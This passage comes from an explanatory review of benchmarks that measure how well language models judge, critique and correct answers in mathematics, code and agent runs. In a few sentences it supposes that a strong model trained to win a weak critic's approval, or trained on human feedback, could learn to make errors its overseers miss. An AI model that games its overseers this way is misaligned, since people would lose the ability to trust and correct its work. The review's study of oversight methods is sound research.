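| Solving OlympiadBench problems | 47.6% | 44.2% |
| Correcting MATH solutions | 73.1% | 71.6% |
| Correcting OlympiadBench solutions | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Locating errors in MATH solutions (balanced F1) | 52.1 | 61.8 |
| Locating errors in OlympiadBench solutions (balanced F1) | 32.5 | 54.6 |

The Math model did slightly better at solving and correcting, but these leads could be partly chance because each set had fewer than 300 problems. It was far behind at locating errors, and the gap was widest on Olympiad problems. The two benchmarks use different samples of problems and solutions, but this difference is unlikely to explain a 22-point deficit.

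Scoring explains some of this contrast, because RealCritic scores depend more directly on solving skill than ProcessBench scores do. The Math model scored lower on ProcessBench entirely because it missed more errors, since it accepted flawless solutions slightly more often than the general model did. Like Phi-2, it seems to have learned to produce solutions but not to find errors in them.

Its corrections were not uniformly good either. It solved 86.3% of the science and mathematics questions in MMLU-STEM, the highest score of the six models, but when it corrected other models' answers to such questions, only 38.0% of the results were right. This one set accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between its average solving and correction scores. The multiple-choice format alone cannot explain the low correction score, because the model did about equally well at solving and correcting on GPQA,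 which has the same format.

Zheng and colleagues similarly write that open models were catching up with proprietary ones at solving problems but remained well behind o1-mini in critique.

### Differences between kinds of task

Lin and colleagues also compared solving and critique within each kind of task. Models were worse at critique than at solving on algorithmic tasks, but better at critique in mathematics and coding. The paper argues that algorithmic tasks depend on attention to detail, where a wrong answer easily misleads a model, while coding depends mainly on logic, and mathematics depends on both.

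This comparison is difficult because accuracy, the measure of solving, and error F1, the measure of critique, are not on the same scale. Error F1 depends on the share of answers that are wrong. For example, a critic could be equally good at judging mathematics and algorithmic answers, correctly judging three-quarters of the wrong answers and three-quarters of the right ones in each set. Its error F1 would be about 80 on the mathematics answers, of which 66% are wrong, but only 67 on the algorithmic answers, of which 34% are wrong.

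When models score high on solving a task, few of the collected answers are wrong, which lowers the error F1 of any given critic. Critique will therefore tend to look worse than solving on easy tasks and better on hard ones, even if models judge answers equally well on both. The table gives averages over the 15 models, along with the error F1 of a critic that guesses and the correlation between solving and critique within each task.

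| Task | Answers that are wrong | Questions solved | Error F1 | Error F1 from guessing | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66% | 35.1% | 48.3 | 57.1 | 0.82 |
| Coding | 63% | 37.9% | 49.2 | 55.7 | 0.61 |
| Commonsense | 44% | 49.1% | 54.1 | 46.8 | 0.47 |
| Symbolic reasoning | 35% | 70.1% | 49.7 | 40.8 | 0.69 |
| Algorithmic | 34% | 65.3% | 26.8 | 40.5 | 0.45 |

In mathematics and coding, where models supposedly critique better than they solve, the average critic did worse than guessing. In symbolic reasoning, the average critic beat guessing by 9 points, although Lin and colleagues count this among the tasks that models critique poorly. Guessing is a flawed baseline, but the ranking of tasks clearly depends on which baseline is used.

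The evidence for a weakness on algorithmic tasks is stronger. Symbolic and algorithmic tasks have almost the same share of wrong answers, so their error F1 scores are comparable, and models did much worse on the algorithmic ones (26.8 to 49.7). GPT-4 solved both kinds about equally well, with 93.3% of the symbolic questions and 94.7% of the algorithmic ones correct, but its error F1 was 90.8 on symbolic tasks and only 63.5 on algorithmic ones.

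Many models almost never objected on these tasks. Vicuna-7B's score of 2.04 is consistent with only two objections to the 282 answers, one of them justified. The category is also narrow, since 250 of the 282 questions involve counting the objects in a list and the other 32 involve repeating words according to an instruction. One of these calls for the phrase "all cars eat gas" four times, without the words that start with vowels on the odd repetitions. A wrong count or a missing word leaves no visible flaw in the reasoning, so a critic has to redo the task to notice it. That may be why critics do so poorly here, and the same difficulty may not arise in other detailed work.

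The relationship between correcting and solving also varies by task. In mathematics, Lin and colleagues found that 34% of the original answers were right, but a model's corrections improved on them only if the model could solve more than about 41% of the questions itself. In coding, they report an improvement as soon as a model's solving accuracy passed that of the original programs. Phi-2 is again an exception. Its solving accuracy was 50.2%, but its corrections lowered the share of correct programs from 37.1% to 35.3%.

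### Whether models judge best the problems they can solve

A model's average scores do not show whether it solves and judges the same problems well. Luo and colleagues approached this question through certainty, which they measured by having a model answer a question many times and comparing its two most common answers:

certainty = −log(count of the second most common answer / count of the most common answer).

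If 51 of 100 answers agree on one result and 49 on another, the ratio is close to 1 and certainty is close to 0. If 80 agree on one result and only 10 on the next most common, the ratio is 1/8 and certainty is 3, using logarithms to base 2 (the base that fits the published figures). The razor problem has a certainty of 0.11, so PaLM-2 gave its two most common answers almost equally often. Certainty can be calculated without knowing the right answer, unlike the correctness rate, which is the ratio of right answers to the most common wrong one. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time therefore still has high certainty.

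PaLM-2 critics were more accurate on questions with higher certainty and on questions with a higher correctness rate. Luo and colleagues conclude that when a question is hard to answer, answers to it are also hard to judge. They show the relation in graphs but give no coefficients, so its strength is uncertain.

A link between solving and judging skill has two possible explanations. Knowing how to solve a problem may help a model judge answers to it, or some problems may be easy for any model to both solve and judge. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) splits the answers a model judges into two groups, according to the model's own ability to answer the questions, and finds a large gap in how well it judges them. The paper then considers whether differences between the questions in the two groups could account for the gap. Models in the experiment judge one answer at a time, because choosing the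 better of two answers turns judging into a multiple-choice problem, which the model may answer by solving it.

For the Tsinghua benchmark, Lin and colleagues sorted questions by which of three tasks a model got right: solving the question, judging a given answer and correcting that answer. For every model, the three sets of questions overlapped only partly. Larger models were more consistent and failed all three tasks on fewer questions. Surprisingly, models sometimes solved a question and corrected the given answer but misjudged whether that answer was right. On many other questions, only the judgment was right, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign that models have considerable knowledge that they do not express when solving or correcting.

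That conclusion needs a comparison with chance. A model that solves 48% of the questions, the average in this benchmark, and guesses every verdict at random would judge correctly but fail to solve about 26% of the questions, and solve but misjudge about 24%. Both kinds of mismatch would therefore be common even if the model had no hidden knowledge. The greater consistency of large models would also be expected if they simply got more answers right on each task.

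#### Results that control for difficulty

Zhou and colleagues separated the effect of solving skill from that of problem difficulty by comparing critics on problems with similar average success rates. The 15 models answered 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and language-based reasoning, 64 times each. The models then judged a selection of the answers, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers where possible. Zhou and colleagues measured critique skill by balanced accuracy, which avoids the problems of comparing error F1 across tasks.

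Over all problems together, balanced accuracy rose almost in a straight line with solving skill, though less neatly in language-based reasoning. Comparing problems of similar difficulty gave a more complicated picture:

| Problems | Average success rate | Relation between solving skill and critique |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10–30% | Levels off near 65% balanced accuracy in mathematics, flat in the other two subjects |
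| Medium | 40–50% | Close to a straight line, with a correlation above 0.9 |
| Easy | 80–90% | Steady up to a solving skill of about 90%, then much steeper |

On medium problems, better solvers were also better critics. These problems were equally difficult for every critic, so an uneven mix of easy and hard problems cannot explain the link. On hard problems, better solvers were little or no better as critics. In language-based reasoning, critics did worse than guessing on the hard problems.

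Zhou and colleagues summarise the two extremes differently in their introduction than in their detailed results, saying that critique skill levels off on easy problems and shows a threshold on hard ones. The detailed results are more reliable because they come with figures, and because stronger critics also had little advantage on the hardest problems in a later experiment in the paper. These results weaken the case that difficult benchmarks make critique skill seem to appear suddenly, since the steep rise came on easy problems.

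In the same study, critics accepted a smaller share of right answers as problems got harder, but the share of wrong answers they caught showed no clear trend. Critics often solve the problem themselves and compare the given answer with their own. If their own is wrong, they reject a right answer because it differs. When critics rejected right answers to hard problems, another language model found a solving mistake in their reasoning 39.1% of the time.

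Solving skill therefore seems to matter most for recognising that an answer is right. To reject a wrong answer, a critic may only need to notice a contradiction or a bad calculation, which it can do even if it can't solve the problem. How often it can do this depends partly on how strong the model that wrote the answer is. But critics also reject right answers without making a solving mistake, which was the case for about 60% of the wrongly rejected answers on hard problems.

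Differences in solving skill also have a limited effect on how useful a critic is. Zhou and colleagues used critics to filter sampled mathematics answers, keeping only those a critic accepted, and measured how much this raised the share of right answers. GPT-4o's advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B was greatest on problems of medium difficulty and shrank on the easiest and hardest ones. On easy problems, even the weaker critic recognised most right answers, so there was little left to gain. On hard problems, both critics struggled. In both cases, filtering with either critic raised the share of right answers by no more than about 10 percentage points.

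### Whether training one skill improves the other

A correlation between solving and critique skill across models cannot show that learning to solve problems makes a model a better critic. Developers with more computing power and better data usually improve many skills at once, so the two could rise together without either causing the other.

The Tsinghua scores include four base models together with versions that had further training, which gives a first indication:

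| Model | Change in questions solved (points) | Change in error F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, base to chat | +2.6 | +1.0 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, base to chat | +2.3 | +15.3 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, base to chat | −4.0 | +7.4 |
| Mixtral-8×7B, base to instruction-tuned | +1.6 | −10.3 |

Critique and solving skill moved in opposite directions in two of the four cases, and the size of the change in one was a poor guide to the change in the other. Lin and colleagues argue that training on human feedback reduced the LLaMA-2 models' solving ability, but this happened only at 70 billion parameters. However, none of this training specifically targeted solving.

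*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) tracks how a model's problem solving and its self-verification, the ability to judge whether its own answers are right, change during training. Training a model to solve problems did not improve its self-verification, but training it to verify its own answers did improve its solving. On several benchmarks, the gain was comparable to that from ordinary training on solving.

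This asymmetry is compatible with the correlations between solving and critique skill across models, because better data or larger size could improve both skills even if training on solving alone adds nothing to critique. It would also fit the Qwen2.5-Math models, which have extra mathematical training and are slightly better at solving but much worse at locating errors. But the experiment covers only models judging their own answers. As a model gets better at solving, its remaining mistakes may become harder to notice, so its self-verification score could stay level even as it gets better at judging others' work.

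The gain in solving from training on verdicts is easier to explain. A critic that works out its own solution to check an answer, as Zhou and colleagues observed, also practises solving the problem. Training on verdicts might therefore teach a model to solve, while training on solutions gives it no practice at deciding whether a finished answer is wrong. The researchers then combined the two in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. They treated solving and self-verification as separate goals, and in one version they added a phase of verification training after every few steps of training on solving.

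## Judging weaker models, stronger models and oneself

A critic's score also depends on which model wrote the answers it judges. Researchers study this with a grid that has a row for each critic and a column for each author, and each cell holds that critic's score on that author's answers. If the rows and columns list the same models in the same order, the diagonal holds the self-critique scores.

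To find out whether a model is unusually bad at judging itself, one should compare its self-critique score with the scores of similarly able critics in the same column, since they all judge the same answers. Along a row, one critic judges different models' answers, so a low score may only mean that one model's errors are hard to see.

### Slips and false beliefs in PaLM-2

Luo and colleagues compared five sizes of PaLM-2 as critics of one another's answers. For this analysis, they included answers from the two smallest models, which they had left out of Google CriticBench. Larger critics were generally good at judging the small models' answers, which is unsurprising because small models tend to make more obvious errors.

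Larger models judged their own answers more accurately than smaller ones did on GSM8K's grade-school math problems, but models of every size did about as well as guessing on TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions. Models of every size also judged their own Python programs poorly, but this is weak evidence about self-critique in particular, because even PaLM-2-L judged only 54.14% of the benchmark's programs correctly.

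Luo and colleagues suggest that the two question sets produce different kinds of wrong answer. Most errors on GSM8K are slips in reasoning or calculation, which a model can catch when it checks its answer, as PaLM-2-L did in the razor problem. Wrong answers on TruthfulQA come largely from falsehoods the model has learned, and it will use the same falsehoods when it checks. For example, a model that has learned the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains will give that answer and then approve it.

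PaLM-2-L's scores fit this explanation. It judged the benchmark's TruthfulQA answers clearly better than chance overall but its own answers no better than chance, so its advantage over chance probably came from the smaller models' answers. However, the same pattern would appear if its own wrong answers were more convincing.

This explanation is less certain because Luo and colleagues kept mainly questions on which PaLM-2 was unsure. A model that was confidently wrong would give the same wrong answer almost every time, so this filter should have removed many of the clearest such cases. On the remaining questions, PaLM-2 may have judged its answers badly because it was unsure rather than confidently wrong.

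This explanation is a hypothesis, which researchers could test by sorting a model's wrong answers by how often it repeats them when asked again. If false beliefs are the cause, the model should be most likely to approve the errors it repeats most. Researchers could also give the same answers to an equally able critic trained on different data. That critic should do better if the false beliefs are specific to the model that wrote the answers, but not if both models learned them from the web. If the hypothesis is right, a reliable reference text should also help the model much more on TruthfulQA than rechecking its answers without one.

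Luo and colleagues got some benefit from self-critique in mathematics. They had a model answer each GSM8K problem 64 times, discard the answers it judged wrong, and return the most common of the rest. To save computation, the model checked its answers only on problems where it had low certainty. Compared with a majority vote, accuracy rose from 91.3% to 92.7% for PaLM-2, from 83.5% to 84.0% for ChatGPT and from 95.8% to 96.2% for GPT-4. Self-critique thus removed about a sixth of the errors PaLM-2 made with majority voting, but the other two gains are small enough to be chance.

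### Weaker critics that beat a stronger model's self-critique

Lin and colleagues made a similar grid for the Tsinghua CriticBench, whose answers come from eight models. They set each model's score for critiquing its own answers to zero and reported other critics' scores on those answers relative to it. Stronger models were better critics overall, and weaker models' answers were easier to judge. But some weaker models judged a stronger model's answers nearly as well as the stronger model did, or better. UltraCM, one of the two trained critics, judged GPT-4's answers nearly as well as GPT-4 did.

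This does not show that weak critics can supervise strong authors in general, partly because a critic that rejects every answer can get a higher error F1 than a more careful one. Suppose that half of a model's answers are wrong, that it catches 40% of these errors, and that 80% of its objections are justified. Its error F1 for self-critique is then 53.3, while a weak critic that rejected all the same answers would score 66.7.

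Some of the exceptions may be due to chance. The eight author models wrote about 3,800 answers, fewer than 500 each, and the 17 critics give more than 100 comparisons with a self-critique score. With that many comparisons, a few weak critics would score higher than the author model itself by luck alone.

The answers in the benchmark were also written without regard to the critics. A strong model trained to win a weak critic's approval could learn to make the kinds of errors that the critic misses, which would make its answers harder for that critic to judge than the ones in the benchmark.

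Lin and colleagues also conclude that weaker models sometimes correct a stronger model's answers better than the stronger model itself does. The grid covers only critique scores, so it cannot support a claim about corrections.

### When the critic and the author improve together

Training on human feedback carries a similar risk, because a model may learn to produce answers whose flaws people overlook. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) studied whether models could point out such flaws. They fine-tuned each of five pretrained models of different ability to summarise one aspect of a passage and to criticise such summaries. In one example, the task is to summarise the setting of a story about a quiet king called Steve. The summary gives the setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the summary should mention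 that the setting is a video game, Minecraft.

The team also tested different combinations of critic model and summary-writing model, and people judged whether each critique was helpful. When critiquing summaries by the same model, larger critics wrote helpful critiques more often. But summaries by larger models were harder to criticise, whichever model was the critic.

The larger models' summaries were harder to criticise partly because they had fewer flaws. People found nothing to criticise in under 15% of the weakest model's summaries and in over 30% of the strongest model's. But the larger models' summaries were harder to criticise even among those in which people had found a flaw, most likely because larger models avoid the obvious flaws first and the remaining ones are subtler.

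People's judgments are an imperfect standard here. In another experiment, people found flaws in 54% of the best model's summaries when working alone, and in 78% when they could read the model's critiques. When someone had deliberately written a misleading summary, the share of readers who found the intended flaw rose from 27% without critiques to 45% with them. Some summaries that looked flawless in the grid may therefore have had flaws that nobody noticed.

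Larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, even though the flaws in those summaries were subtler. Their critique skill had grown faster than the difficulty of finding the flaws. But Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to treat this as a general law. The trend was less clear on four artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers, and they did not know whether it would hold after reinforcement learning.

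They also tested whether models could detect that a summary was poor without being able to describe its flaws. A model wrote two summaries, and the researchers picked one based on either the model's verdicts or how serious a valid flaw its critiques had identified. Picking by verdict gave better summaries, and its advantage stayed about the same across model sizes. Larger models therefore still seemed to detect problems that their critiques left out. But a verdict can also rest on irrelevant clues, such as a style that the model associates with careless writers. Critiques did better than verdicts on addition and reading-comprehension questions.

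#### Fixed and improving authors

Most benchmarks test critics on a fixed set of answers, so they cannot show whether critique skill keeps pace with the author's errors. A simple formula makes the difference clear. Let c be the critic's skill and a the subtlety of the author's errors, and suppose that

chance of catching an error = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c − a))).

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* uses a formula of this kind to score contests between eight models. The chance that an answer survives depends on the strength of the model that wrote it minus the strength of the model that set the question and looked for errors.

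Suppose that c starts at 0 and rises by 1 with each new model. In a fixed test set, a stays at 0. In the model's own answers, a rises too, and the result depends on how fast:

| Model | Fixed answers | Own answers: a rises by 0.5 | Own answers: a rises by 1 | Own answers: a rises by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 73% | 62% | 50% | 38% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% |
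| 4 | 95% | 82% | 50% | 18% |

All four columns describe the same critics. On a benchmark with fixed answers, their detection rate would rise from 50% to 95% even if the share of their own errors they caught did not increase. The summaries in the study by Saunders and colleagues resemble the case where a rises by 0.5, since self-critique improved even though the flaws were subtler.

Fewer errors can go unnoticed as a model improves, even if its detection rate stays constant. If its share of wrong answers falls from 40% to 10% and it always catches half of them, the share of answers with an unnoticed error falls from 20% to 5%. This improvement comes entirely from better answers, and anyone who expected the model to catch 95% of its errors would be badly misled, because it still catches only half.

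### Models that revise their own solutions

In RealCritic, Tang and colleagues had six models solve each problem and then critique and correct their own solution. All five conventional models did worse after self-critique, by 1.8 to 5.1 points on average, while the reasoning model o1-mini gained 3.3. Most of the conventional models' losses came from two of the eight problem sets, GPQA and MMLU-STEM, which consist of multiple-choice questions.

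| Model | Solved directly | After self-critique | Change | Change on GPQA and MMLU-STEM | Change on the other six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | −1.8 | −7.6 | +0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | −2.9 | −10.2 | −0.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | −4.3 | −9.9 | −2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | −4.6 | −13.7 | −1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 67.6% | 62.5% | −5.1 | −18.3 | −0.7 |
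| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | +3.3 | −25.6 | +12.9 |

On the other six sets, the conventional models' scores mostly changed little after self-critique. The large losses elsewhere may partly reflect the prompt, which introduces every item as a math problem and prescribes a long layout for the critique and correction. The prompt cannot be the whole explanation, because the conventional models lost only 0.8 to 3.0 points on ARC, which also has multiple-choice questions. Tang and colleagues suggest that self-critique is harder in specialised fields that need deep subject knowledge.

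#### How much o1-mini really gained

Nearly all of o1-mini's average gain depends on its oddly low direct scores on ARC (68.1%) and College Math (20.1%).

Tang and colleagues report that o1-mini turned wrong answers into right ones at rates of 25.85% on ARC and 24.37% on College Math. These rates match shares of all the questions (68 of 263 and 68 of 279), rather than only those it first got wrong. On ARC, o1-mini had given only 84 wrong answers, so it corrected 81% of them in a single review. Its errors on these school science questions therefore probably did not come mainly from not knowing the answers.

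This supports the suspicion that the scoring program rejected many correct answers because of their format. The direct prompt specifies only step-by-step reasoning and a boxed final answer, whereas the critique prompt sets out a detailed structure that ends with the answer. Tang and colleagues do not say that format caused the low scores, so this is an inference.

If o1-mini had matched the lowest direct score among the other five models on each of these two sets, its average change would have been a loss of about 1.6 points, roughly the same as Mistral Large's, instead of a gain of 3.3. Its gains on competition problems, 10.1 points on MATH and 6.4 on OlympiadBench, look more reliable because its direct scores there were similar to the other models' or better.

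#### Repairing wrong answers and spoiling right ones

For most of the conventional models, self-critique turned fewer than 5% of answers from wrong to right, and on some sets it turned more than 10% from right to wrong. The models corrected many more answers when they critiqued other models' solutions. On ARC and GSM8K, they corrected 30% to 45% of all solutions. Since only about half of those solutions were wrong, this was roughly 60% to 90% of the wrong ones. But on GPQA and MMLU-STEM, they also turned 15% to 30% of all solutions from right to wrong, or roughly 30% to 60% of the right ones.

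The repair figures for self-critique are low partly because there were few wrong answers to repair. GPT-4o solved 94.9% of the GSM8K problems directly, so self-critique could have repaired at most 5.1% of its answers. These were also errors that GPT-4o had made itself, whereas other models' errors included many that it would not have made.

Whether self-critique pays off depends on the model's accuracy before the review. If p is that accuracy, r the share of wrong answers that the model repairs, and s the share of right answers that it spoils, then

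change in accuracy = r × (1 − p) − s × p.

A model that repairs 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones gains 10 percentage points if it starts at 50% accuracy, breaks even at 75%, and loses 6 points at 90%. At the same repair rate, a model with higher starting accuracy must spoil a smaller share of its right answers to avoid losing accuracy.

Self-critique also uses computation that could go into other methods. Saunders and colleagues found that their larger models improved their summaries by revising them in response to a critique, while small models gained little or nothing. But revising a summary eight times without a critique and choosing the best version may have worked even better.

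### Critics from the author's own family

Models from the same family have similar training, so they may miss the same errors. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* with 37 open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 series. The models judged one another's answers on nine datasets of mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. The researchers compared self-critique with critique of other models in the same family and in different families.

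They measured how much a critic helps when it filters an author's answers:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right.

If a model answers half of its questions correctly, and a critic accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, then 75% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 25 points. Lu and colleagues checked this measure on 144 pairs of models by having the answering model write new answers until the critic accepted one, with a limit of ten. The calculated gains closely tracked the real improvements.

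Self-critique gave the smallest gains, and critique by models from other families gave the largest. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly fewer of those from other families. In both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, reasoning training raised the gains from cross-family critique but lowered those from self-critique.

Lu and colleagues attribute much of this to a bias towards familiar reasoning. They converted the solutions of 12 models into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and used these to compare each critic's solutions with those of the model it was judging. The more similar the solutions were, the more wrong answers the critic accepted, even when the two models came from different families.

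Reasoning models may also gain little from self-critique because they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. These phrases are a crude sign of checking, since a model can write "wait" without finding anything, but the difference is large.

The averages also overstate the effect of family because they do not hold the author constant. A strong model's self-critique score is based on its own answers, while its score across families includes many answers by weaker authors, whose errors are easier to spot. Strong authors also have less room for improvement. With the same acceptance rates as above, an author that is right 90% of the time would gain about 6 points, compared with 25 for the author that is right half the time. Strong critics would therefore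 help other families more than themselves even if they had no bias.

Lu and colleagues' definition of a family probably makes the measured difference between families smaller than it would otherwise be. They treat the base and further-trained versions of a model series as separate families, so a Llama 3 base model that judges a further-trained Llama 3 model counts as a critic from another family. The DeepSeek models in this size range are versions of Llama and Qwen models trained on R1's reasoning, so they also share much of their training with critics that are counted as unrelated.

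A fairer test gives the same answers to critics from several families. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) did this for 615 questions, with small judge models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google regrading answers from one model from each company. A judge that favours its own family should rate that family's answers higher, relative to the others, than the other judges do.

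Results on solving problems give indirect evidence of how well newer models would find errors. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) compares nine configurations of recent models on 100 questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85 of them, and at least one other configuration solved 11 of the 15 it missed. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each solved only two of those 15, so OpenAI's and Google's models must have solved at least seven that all three Claude models missed. A critic that checks answers by solving the problem would therefore have been more useful to Opus 5.5 if it came from another company. However, the comparison included six configurations from other companies and only two other Claude models, so the other companies had more chances to solve the questions Opus 5.5 missed.

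In the study by Lu and colleagues, critics helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with questions that depend on factual knowledge. A completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, whereas checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as supplying it. The result also fits the idea that models share false beliefs more than they share careless errors, although self-critique helped little on any of the nine datasets, including the mathematical ones.

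Several critics can all miss the same error if they share a blind spot. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, a question enters the contest only if the answer given by the model that wrote it survives criticism from every other model. The paper acknowledges that such an answer has only withstood the available critics and may still be wrong. A stronger critic, or one with different blind spots, could still find an error in it.

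## Finding errors in code, agent runs and scientific papers

Most of the evidence so far comes from mathematics, where solutions are short and a critic can check each step by reading it. Code, agent runs and scientific papers are harder to check this way. Whether a program is correct depends on how it behaves on inputs that aren't in its text. An AI agent acts on websites and databases that the critic sees only through the record of the run. In a scientific paper, the evidence against a claim may be many pages away from it.

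### Two benchmarks that disagree about code

Code was the hardest of the three subjects in Google CriticBench. Its coding part, Critic-HumanEval, has 541 correct and 541 incorrect programs. PaLM-2-L, the strongest base model tested, judged 54.14% of them correctly without running them, only about 45 more programs than expected from guessing.

Luo and colleagues chose incorrect programs that pass most of their unit tests, so the programs usually handle ordinary inputs and fail in a corner case. To reject such a program by reading it, a critic has to think of that case and trace the program through it line by line. The researchers note that this is often hard even for expert software engineers.

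Some of the labels may be wrong too. One exercise is to write a program that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. Luo and colleagues print a solution that they label correct, but it checks whether the distance is less than *or equal to* the threshold. Given 1.0, 1.5 and a threshold of 0.5, it would return true, although the numbers are exactly 0.5 apart. The unit tests evidently miss this case, so a critic that spotted the bug would be marked wrong.

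On the Tsinghua CriticBench, Lin and colleagues count code among the subjects where models are better at critiquing answers than at producing them. GPT-4 had an error F1 of 91.4 on code, almost as high as its 92.6 in mathematics. This is hard to reconcile with PaLM-2-L's performance on code, which was barely better than guessing.

The different metrics do not explain this. Of the 464 programs in the Tsinghua set, 292 are wrong, so a given error F1 is possible only within a certain range of accuracies. GPT-4's accuracy must have been between 88% and 90%. The base version of LLaMA-2-70B, a fairer comparison for PaLM-2-L, had an error F1 of 53.7, so its accuracy was at most 60%. Rejecting every program would have given an accuracy of 63% and an error F1 of 77.2, and only GPT-4 had a higher F1.

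The two benchmarks therefore largely agree about base models, and most of the apparent conflict comes from GPT-4. The choice of programs probably matters too. Both benchmarks use HumanEval's exercises, but Lin and colleagues drew answers at random, without favouring programs that almost work. They took the other 300 programs from MBPP, a set of mostly basic Python exercises. Only testing the same critic on both sets could separate the effect of the model from that of the programs.

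### Choosing between two programs

Newer models write better code, so their remaining errors are harder to spot. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,055 programming-contest problems published between May 2023 and April 2025, with answers by models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The critic sees two answers, exactly one of which is correct, and has to pick the correct one without running any code.

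The benchmark has 5,352 such pairs. In 2,103 of them, the answers are programs written to solve the problem. In another 2,409, the critic also sees a failed program with its error message and chooses between two repairs. The remaining 840 pairs are unit tests, each giving an input and the output that a correct program should return.

Guessing gets 50% here, as on Critic-HumanEval, but choosing between two programs is easier than judging one alone. Suppose that a critic forms an impression of how sound each program is, and that its impressions of right and wrong programs follow two bell curves of equal width, d standard deviations apart. Then

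accuracy on single programs = Φ(d/2),

accuracy on pairs = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A critic that judges 75% of single programs correctly, using the best possible cut-off, would choose correctly in about 83% of pairs. The format also hides a critic's tendency to accept or reject too much, because it can neither accept both programs nor reject both.

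Jiang and colleagues tested 26 critics and found that reasoning models consistently beat the others, as they do in mathematics. Even Qwen3-8B did better than some critics of up to 70 billion parameters trained specifically to judge answers. The prompt for general models may have helped, since it told them to write their own solution before comparing the two answers. This would help a model that is good at programming contests even if it were poor at finding errors in other people's code.

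Every critic scored lower on these programs than on the coding problems in older benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was nearly perfect on JudgeBench, an earlier benchmark. Swapping the order of the two answers could change a critic's accuracy substantially, so the researchers tested each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

Accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the code. The researchers sorted the pairs into easy, medium and hard by how many of the strongest critics judged them correctly, and their counts show which authors' programs were hardest to judge:

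| Author of both programs | Pairs | Share that were hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 256 | 53% |
| Qwen3-235B | 218 | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 430 | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 389 | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 285 | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 200 | 33% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 325 | 22% |

More capable Google models wrote programs that were harder to judge, and both Claude 4 models' programs were harder to judge than Claude 3.7's. This fits OpenAI's finding that larger models' summaries are harder to criticise. But the benchmark included a model's programs for a problem only if the model had solved it in some attempts and failed in others. Stronger models' programs therefore probably come from harder problems, which could produce the same trend. The large gap between Google's and Anthropic's models is harder to explain. Style may play a part, since critics did better when they saw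 a model's full response, including its comments and reasoning, than when they saw only the code.

*Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of language models as judges in software engineering, cites earlier research in which models judged programs one at a time. Smaller or open models often passed incorrect code as correct, while large proprietary models such as GPT-4-turbo were the most reliable. The small Qwen2.5-Coder models also often accepted incorrect work when they judged mathematics.

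### What running the code would change

Luo and colleagues expect that critics would do notably better on Critic-HumanEval if they could run the programs, but did not test this. Jiang and colleagues left execution out on purpose because setting up an environment for every program takes a lot of resources when there are many to check.

A critic that can run a program doesn't have to trace by hand what it does on a given input. But the critic must still choose an input that exposes the error and know what the right output would be. In the threshold exercise, the program would return "true" for 1.0 and 1.5, and the critic would have to read the instructions carefully to see that the answer should be "false".

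The unit-test pairs in CodeJudgeBench, which measure whether critics know the right output, are the hardest part of the benchmark. About 59% of them were hard for the strongest critics, compared with 39% of the pairs of programs and 40% of the pairs of repairs. A critic that can run code should therefore catch crashes and failures on the problem's examples quite easily, but it would gain much less on errors that come from misunderstanding the problem, because its own tests could contain the same misunderstanding. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to give the same critics the same programs with and without an interpreter.

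### Labelling the steps of AI agents

An agent's mistakes can do more harm than a wrong solution on paper, because the agent may have sent an email or deleted a file before anyone objects. *AgentProcessBench* tests critics on 1,000 runs in which five models attempted 200 tasks using tools. The tasks come from four older benchmarks: HotpotQA (questions that require several facts), GAIA (web research), BFCL (use of software tools) and τ²-Bench (simulated conversations with customers).

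The critic labels each of the agent's steps +1 if it is correct and helps with the task, 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. Opening a valid web address that returns an error would get a 0. In one run, the agent gets a −1 for accepting a user's claim without checking it with a tool. After an error, every later step that depends on it also gets a −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated.

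Two experts labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of the 8,509 steps, then settled the rest by discussion. They could see labels suggested by three language models, which may have influenced them a little. When other annotators relabelled 100 runs without these suggestions, they agreed with 84.1% of the original labels.

The table gives results for some of the 20 critics over the whole benchmark. To find the first error, a critic must name the first −1 step or correctly report that there is none.

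| Critic | Steps labelled correctly | First error found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, with reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, minimal reasoning | 78.3% | 55.0% |
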